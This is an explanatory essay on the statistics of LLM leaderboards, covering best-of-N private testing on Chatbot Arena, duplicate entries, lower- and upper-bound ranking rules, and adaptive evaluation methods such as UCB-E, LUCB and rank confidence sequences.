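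"The Leaderboard Illusion" measures the benefit of training on Chatbot Arena data by comparing versions of one model trained with different amounts of it. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that an AI judge decides the winners on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show whether human voters would also favor the model. If the gain did carry over to human votes, collecting new votes would not remove it, because the training changes the model itself.

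### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's current policy follows some of them more closely than others.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers cannot stop a test of a public model, and Arena publishes the score. They can withdraw private variants, and Arena gives them those results privately. |
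| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, within the limits of Arena's system. The policy gives no number. |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | Arena may retire models for several reasons, such as a newer version or a cheaper and better rival. The policy sets no equal rates. |
| Send more votes to the most uncertain comparisons | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments. |
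| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list. |

The main safeguard against best-of-N submission is the "preliminary" label that Arena gives to scores from pre-release testing. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had planned to use a similar label only when a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, and only until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The current policy labels every model tested before release, but requires only "enough fresh votes" to remove the label.

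The label works best if the final score leaves out the votes from before release. If a variant gained 11 points by luck on 3,000 private votes, the gain would shrink after 3,000 more votes after release. It would fall to about 5.5 points if Arena counts both sets, and to zero on average if it counts only the new ones. The policy doesn't specify whether the final score includes the private votes.

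### Why lower bounds don't remove the advantage

When all published scores are based on the same number of items, ranking by lower bounds gives the same order as ranking by observed scores, so a best-of-N submission keeps its full advantage.

Suppose one developer tests ten variants, each with a true pass rate of 80%, on 100 separate items per variant. As in the earlier example of ten equally good models, the best score is on average 6.0 points above the true rate. An honest developer who tests one equally good model trails by an average of 6.0 points on scores and 6.7 points on lower bounds. The developer with ten variants ranks first about ten times out of eleven under either rule.

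Larger tests do reduce the advantage. The next table gives the honest developer a better model, with a true pass rate of 84%.

| Items per model | Average inflation of the best of ten | Chance that it outranks the better model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 points | about two-thirds |
| 400 | 3 points | about one-third |
| 1,600 | 1.5 points | about 1% |

Disclosure also helps, because an evaluator who knows about all ten variants can use the wider margin for ten comparisons, a z of 2.81. This lowers the bound for 86 passes out of 100 from 77.9% to 73.6%. If the evaluator can see all ten scores and knows that the variants are nearly identical, the average score of about 80% is a better estimate of each variant's performance than the highest score.

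*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested the other remedy, scoring the winner on separate data. In its simulations, choosing the best candidate and reporting its score on the same items inflated that score by 1.5 points with three candidates and 4.0 points with 50. The paper concludes that a comparison of two best-of-N scores is "partly measuring who searched harder". Repeatedly splitting the items, so that the winner was chosen on some and scored on others, kept the average error within 0.4 points.

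Adding more items doesn't reduce the luck that comes from how answers are scored. Messing also simulated replacing Arena's voters with one AI judge and one wording of its instructions. Even with 3,464 matches per model, a developer who could choose the best of 27 results would gain 41 points, because the judge's quirks don't average out over more matches. With three judges and five wordings, the gain fell to 7 points. A lower bound based only on the number of matches wouldn't account for this error.

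### When the variants are alike

Variants of one model tend to fail the same items, so 27 of them provide fewer than 27 independent chances. If every variant's score has a standard error of e, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the best score overstates the truth by an average of

κ × e × √(1 − ρ)

where κ is again the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. If the ten variants with 100 items each had all faced the same items, a correlation of 0.56 would cut the inflation from about 6 points to about 4. Separate votes, as on Arena, provide less of this protection.

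Outsiders do not know how many variants a developer tested or how correlated the variants are. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead no longer holds. For a range of plausible correlations, they find that 27 variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

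Yang and Chen examined 394 comparisons between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391, the lead was not statistically significant even before any correction for hidden variants. The top model's lead was one of the three exceptions. It would remain significant after correcting for up to eight hidden variants if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.56. For 27 variants, the correlation would have to be at least 0.85. The number 27 comes from Meta's testing on Arena, and Yang and Chen have no evidence that anyone did the same on this leaderboard.

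The relevant correlation depends on how the leaderboard combines its tests. In one family of five variants, the correlation was 0.90 across all items but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmarks. The average weighted both benchmarks equally, although one had 14,042 items and the other 1,319. The smaller one contributed 91% of the chance variation in the average, so a lucky average would come mostly from luck on that benchmark. The correlation also depends on the sampling assumption, and for the average it rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the larger benchmark instead of single items.

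They suggest that leaderboards ask developers how many candidates they tested and request a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any results. The number alone would not prove that they fixed the list in advance.

### Entering the same model twice

Even without private testing, a developer can get extra chances by publicly entering several copies of one model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game between developers who each want to have the top model on the leaderboards they care about.

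An extra copy has two effects. It gives the developer another random draw of votes, which always helps. It also adds a competitor, which changes every model's matches and can help or hurt. Hays and colleagues prove that the first effect outweighs the second if there are enough models and votes, and if the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning. For a simple case, suppose n developers have equally good models and one of them enters k copies. Its chance of having the top model is

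k / (k + n − 1)

With ten developers, entering ten copies raises this chance from 10% to 53%.

Hays and colleagues also simulated adding copies of models, using Arena's published scores from January 2026 as the true scores. A single extra copy raised some models by at least seven places. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, such as the coding leaderboard. Their analysis covers rankings by best estimate, but ranking by lower bounds would not solve the problem, because every copy collects its own votes and can end up with an interval as narrow as the original's.

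The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, has developers rank their own models before the voting. No model can then score higher than any model its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1500 and the second 1510, the second drops to 1500. The developer's best score is therefore always that of the copy it ranked first, and the second copy gives it almost no extra chance of winning.

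If developers rank their models correctly, this adjustment never increases the largest error in the scores. But they may have reasons to misreport the ranking. A developer with a slightly better closed model and a slightly worse open one might rank the open model first, so that an unluckily low score for the closed model cannot pull the open one out of first place among open models. Hays and colleagues offer a version that adjusts scores separately within each leaderboard, which removes this incentive. Another version ignores the developer's ranking when two models' intervals no longer overlap.

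Developers can test models privately under this scheme, and doing so can help them rank their models correctly. Hays and colleagues note that developers gain nothing from luck in the private votes as long as the public ranking uses only new votes.

### Stopping early or paying for more tests

Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 85% but passes 28 of its first 30 items. Its score is 93.3% and its Wilson lower bound is 78.7%. Continuing to 500 items would lower the score to about 85.5% on average but raise the lower bound to about 82.1%.

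Ranking by observed scores rewards a developer for stopping after a lucky start, while ranking by lower bounds rewards it for testing further. This is one of the strongest practical arguments for lower bounds, because developers seeking a higher rank then produce information that buyers need. Even so, if a developer checks the lower bound after every item and stops when it looks best, the bound will exceed the true rate more often than the nominal 2.5% of the time.

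Lower bounds also reduce the reward for splitting a fixed testing budget among many variants. The next table shows what a developer can achieve with 1,000 items if every variant has a true pass rate of 80% and the developer publishes only the best result.

| Use of 1,000 items | Average published score | Average lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| One model on 1,000 items | 80.0% | 77.4% |
| Best of 10 variants on 100 items each | 86.0% | 77.8% |
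| Best of 25 variants on 40 items each | 91.5% | 78.9% |

Dividing the budget into 25 short tests gains a developer more than 11 points under the point-estimate rule, but only 1.5 under the lower-bound rule. A developer with enough money to give every variant a full-length test still keeps the whole best-of-N advantage.

Even a developer who enters only one model can benefit from paying for more tests. If Model A kept its pass rate of 92% over 2,000 items instead of 500, its lower bound would rise from 89.3% to 90.7%, although the model would be no better. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost of just under $2 a run, the extra 1,500 items would cost about $2,800. A rival that passed 91% of 10,000 items would have a lower bound of 90.4% and rank above Model A, whose current bound is 89.3%.

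Ranking by shrinkage estimates rewards developers for testing a model more if it is better than the prior mean and penalizes them if it is worse. With a prior worth 20 items and centred on 85%, a model with a true pass rate of 80% has an estimate of 85% if nobody tests it. After 500 items, its estimate would fall to about 80.2%. Its developer gains almost 5 points by avoiding tests, whereas an untested model ranks last under a lower-bound rule.

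Developers cannot simply buy votes on Arena, so the width of a model's interval depends largely on how often the platform shows it. Singh and colleagues found that models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's matches, while those from Reka, a small developer, appeared in at most 3.3%. At equal quality, a model with ten times as many votes has an interval about a third as wide. In the Arena table with margins of 25 points for 605 votes and 12 points for 2,927, ranking by lower bounds would put the model with fewer votes 13 points behind an equally good rival.

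Arena says that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to improve users' experience. It also weights the votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores. The weighting protects a ranking by best estimates, but it doesn't make the intervals equally wide, so decisions about which models to show would directly affect a ranking by lower bounds.

The rule would not always favour incumbents, because a platform can choose to show new models more often. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), an April version of its policy, lists increased sampling of new and leading public models as an example of its adjustments. New models would then lose their disadvantage faster, while models that were neither new nor leading would keep wide intervals for longer.

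A lower-bound rule would make the penalty for uncertainty permanent for models that leave the platform early, because a retired model collects no more votes. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had retired, or nearly stopped showing, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

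## When more test items can be run

The theory that favours lower bounds assumes that a buyer has to choose using data somebody else has already collected. An evaluator who can run more items can also test Model B again.

Testing B further is more useful than testing A, because most of the uncertainty about the comparison comes from B's short record. Running another 38 items on B would cut the standard error of the gap between A and B from 3.5 points to about 2.5, if B kept passing at the same rate. Running them on A instead would leave it at 3.5.

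Those 38 items are also roughly what B needs to overtake A in a pessimistic ranking. If a model passes a share p of its items, its Wilson lower bound reaches a level L once the number of items is

n = z² × L(1 − L) / (p − L)²

If B keeps passing 96.7% of items (p), its lower bound would reach A's 89.3% (L) at about 68 items (n). B has already run 30, so it needs about 38 more. B would overtake A sooner by passing all of its next 19 items or 33 of its next 34, and later by passing 46 of its next 48. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost per run, 38 items would cost about $70.

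More items would also show whether B's early results were lucky. If B passed only 85% of new items, its upper bound would drop below A's after about 56 of them.

### Testing by the upper bound

A common rule is to next test the model with the highest upper bound, which here is B, at 99.4% against A's 94.1%. A model can have a high upper bound because it is good or because it has had little testing. Running more items on it will either confirm that it is good or bring the bound down, so following the rule corrects overestimates.

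Choosing tests by the lower bound would instead send the next item to A, and would keep testing A as long as its lower bound stayed above 83.3%. Meanwhile, B's bound would not change, because B would not be tested.

Whether the upper-bound or lower-bound rule is better depends on how many decisions remain. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies a learner that starts with old data and collects more by using the options. With only one decision left, the upper-bound rule may choose the one option nobody has tried, even when good, well-tested ones are available. Over many decisions, the lower-bound rule does worse because it can overlook a good option that had little data at the start. The paper's algorithm shifts from the lower-bound rule toward the upper-bound rule as decisions accumulate, and at any point it performs nearly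 as well as the better of the two.

A company that must sign a year's contract for one model is close to the single-decision case. A company that routes thousands of small tasks a day and can check the results can risk trying B on some of them. A leaderboard's operator takes even less risk, since a failed test item costs money but harms no user.

### Publishing by the lower bound

A leaderboard's operators can therefore use upper bounds to choose which system gets the next test item, and publish a ranking by lower bounds for buyers who have to choose today.

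*Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* (Zhang and Ying, 2023) combines testing by upper bounds with choosing by lower bounds in a method called "Explore Optimistically then Commit Pessimistically". The method tries every option once, then repeatedly tries the one with the highest upper bound. When testing ends, it commits to the option with the highest lower bound. The two steps suit each other because testing by upper bounds gives the best option the most data, which is when choosing by lower bounds works best. In one version of the method, picking the most-tested option at the end has the same guarantee.

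In simulations, this method lost over 20% less reward than a standard upper-bound rule that never stops exploring. But the method starts with no data, while on an existing leaderboard a model may have a long record only because it is old. New tests take time to outweigh that history.

Using upper bounds to decide which models to test further also biases their scores downward. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 80%, and evaluators give it ten items, then another 90 only if it passed at least eight. If it scores low by chance on the first ten, that score is final, but if it scores high by chance, the additional items usually bring its score back toward 80%. The final score averages 75.7%, more than 4 points too low.

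*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) describes this downward bias as systematic and says it distorts ordinary confidence intervals. But *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that stopping at a favourable moment and picking the option that looks best both push the score up, so the net bias in a published winner's score can go either way. Scoring the winner on new items, with the number of items fixed beforehand, avoids both problems.

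### UCB-E step by step

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2025), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, adapted an upper-bound rule called UCB-E to finding the best of many models on a fixed benchmark with a limited budget. It works as follows:

1. Give every model an infinite upper bound, so that each gets tested at least once.
2. Pick the model with the highest upper bound, leaving out any that has already faced every item.
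3. Draw an item at random from those the model has not faced, run it and score the answer.
4. Set the model's upper bound to its average score plus √(a/n), where n is the number of items it has faced and a controls how much the method explores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then return the model with the highest average score.

Zhou and colleagues set a to 1. Model A's upper bound is then 92.0% + 4.5%, or 96.5%, and B's is 96.7% + 18.3%, or 114.9%, so B gets the next item. The bound can exceed 100% because it is used only to order the models. If B then passed 85% of its new items, the method would give it about 100 of them before returning to A.

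The last step picks the model with the highest observed average. When the data are fixed, this rule can let a new model win by luck on a few items. That risk is much smaller here because a model that leads on few items also has the highest upper bound, so UCB-E tests it next and it has to keep its lead on more items.

Most of the savings come from weak models. The number of items needed to rule out a model is roughly proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is the difference between its score and the best model's. A model 20 points behind needs about a quarter as many items as one 10 points behind.

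In the experiments, Zhou and colleagues hid a complete table of results and revealed each score only when the method selected it. UCB-E and a variant that predicts missing scores found the top performer with 5% to 15% of the usual resources. One table had 153 models and 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Both methods picked a best or nearly best model in all 50 trials using 8% of the scores in that table, while simpler methods that didn't use earlier results needed 80% to 90%.

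The methods need more scores when the candidates are close. In a test of 205 prompts for the same model on school mathematics questions, many prompts scored similarly, and the methods needed more than 20% of the table. The variant that predicts missing scores did better than plain UCB-E on such hard cases but slightly worse on easy ones. Both are designed to find the best candidate, so they test weaker models on few items and leave their scores imprecise.

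### Testing close competitors

A leaderboard that needs a full ranking should use its test items differently. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps testing neighbouring models until the data separate them or the budget runs out. It uses item response theory to choose the most informative item, and takes price into account when choosing which of two close competitors to test.

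The method used 2% of the items to rank four models at a time. Its rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.75 with those from the full benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen items at the same cost. When it ranked one model above another with high confidence, the order was correct 99% of the time. But it left 51% of pairs tied, compared with only 26% in the full data.

The 2% doesn't include the work of estimating the items' difficulties, which required 17 other models to answer every item. Balkır and colleagues calculate that the savings exceed this work after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset. They also warn that their 95% confidence applies to each pair of models separately. With five equally good models, the chance of at least one false ordering is about 18%.

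### Why repeated checks break ordinary intervals

All these methods check the results during testing, but an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a single check, made after a number of items fixed in advance. Each further check is another chance for the interval to be wrong, and evaluators who stop as soon as the result seems decisive are more likely to stop when luck has misled them.

Suppose B's true pass rate is 85%, which is lower than A's. If evaluators run 48 more items and check once at the end, B has a 1.8% chance of overtaking A's lower bound. If they check after every item and stop as soon as B is ahead, the chance is 6.5%.

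The problem grows with more models and more looks at the results. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models on 2,000 items. With a single planned look, standard rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in under 4% of runs. With 200 looks, they did so in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the statistical test.

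An older remedy is to make the intervals wide enough to stay valid however many times the results are checked. *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* (Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues, 2012) does this in a method called LUCB. To find one best model, LUCB compares the current leader's lower bound with the highest upper bound among the other models. It keeps testing the two models with those bounds until the upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by less than a chosen tolerance. The error guarantee holds whatever rule decides which models to test, so an evaluator could combine this stopping rule with upper-bound testing. The models don't have to be tested on the same items.

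The margins are very wide. With two models and an error rate of 5%, the formula at round 530 subtracts 17 points from a model with 500 items and 70 points from one with 30. The single-look version of the same inequality subtracts 6.6 and 27 points, respectively.

### Rank confidence sequences

Khosravi and Huo get narrower results by comparing models item by item. For each pair of models, they imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction λ of it, on every item, that the first model will outscore the second. After each item, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

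1 + λ × (first model's score − second model's score)

With λ at 0.5, the wealth grows by 50% when only the first model passes and shrinks by 50% when only the second does. It stays the same when both pass or both fail.

If the first model is no better than the second, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the wealth cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. Because this limit covers the whole sequence of items, evaluators can check the wealth after every item and stop whenever they like. On a fixed benchmark, the method also adjusts the bets for the items that remain.

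To rank several models, the method starts with every possible order, including ties. Each order implies that some of the bets are not favourable. The method discards an order once the average wealth from those bets reaches 20, and reports only what is true in every remaining order. With 200 looks at the six equally good models, 1.6% of runs produced a false statement.

Khosravi and Huo also applied the method to results from 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. After half of MMLU's 14,042 questions, the method had established 86% of the pairwise orderings that hold on the full test, and 50% of those among the 20 highest-scoring models. An evaluator can also stop testing a model once the question about that model is answered. Checking whether each of the 395 models belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation on MMLU and between 15% and 47% on five other benchmarks, though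 a few models remained undecided on four of those five. None of these runs produced a false statement.

Early in a benchmark, ordinary methods can establish more orderings at a check planned in advance, because they don't have to allow for checks at any time. Suppose A and B have true pass rates of 92% and 96.7% on an unlimited supply of items, and their failures are unrelated. With the default bets, the method that allows checks at any time would typically need about 480 items to show that B is better, while a single planned comparison would have an even chance of doing so with about 190.

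The larger obstacle when coverage is uneven is that both models in a bet must be run on the same item. A's 500 items and B's 30 don't overlap, so the gambler has nothing to bet on. The evaluator would have to fix the list of models in advance and run them all on the same items in the same random order. The evaluator could drop a model early, but could not bring it back or add a new one. Balkır and colleagues choose items based on earlier results, which would not be allowed here either.

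Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, address a different source of chance, the variation between repeated runs of the same benchmark. On school mathematics questions, their method established 41 of the 45 orderings among ten models after two full runs. The method also needs every model to answer every item, and its conclusions apply only to those items, so it would not show how B performs on new ones.

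### Limits on further testing

Cost remains a barrier when models have similar scores. To separate two models that pass about 90% of items and differ by 1 percentage point, an evaluator would need to run each model on roughly 6,900 items if the two were tested on different items. That would cost nearly $13,000 per model at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price. There may also be too few items available. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, and writing hundreds more of the same kind and quality could cost more than running them.

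If B's developer shut it down, no one could test it further, and its lower bound would stay at 83.3%. If the developer replaced it with a new version under the same name, adding the new results to the old 30 would produce a score that described neither version.

Leaked items can make extra testing harmful. Suppose B would pass 85% of unfamiliar items, but saw 60% of the new test items in training and passes all of those. It would then pass 94% of the new items. With enough of them, its lower bound would overtake A's, and more testing would make this wrong ranking look more certain. Testing can also cause leaks, because running a model through a company's interface sends the company the items. Balkır and colleagues add that if an adaptive test keeps choosing the same informative items, developers could optimise for them. They suggest renewing the items and recalibrating periodically.

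Outside testers also depend on developers for access. A company can limit how many requests testers send, or withhold an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. The models with the widest intervals may then be the ones outsiders are least able to test, and the upper-bound rule would keep selecting tests that outsiders cannot run.
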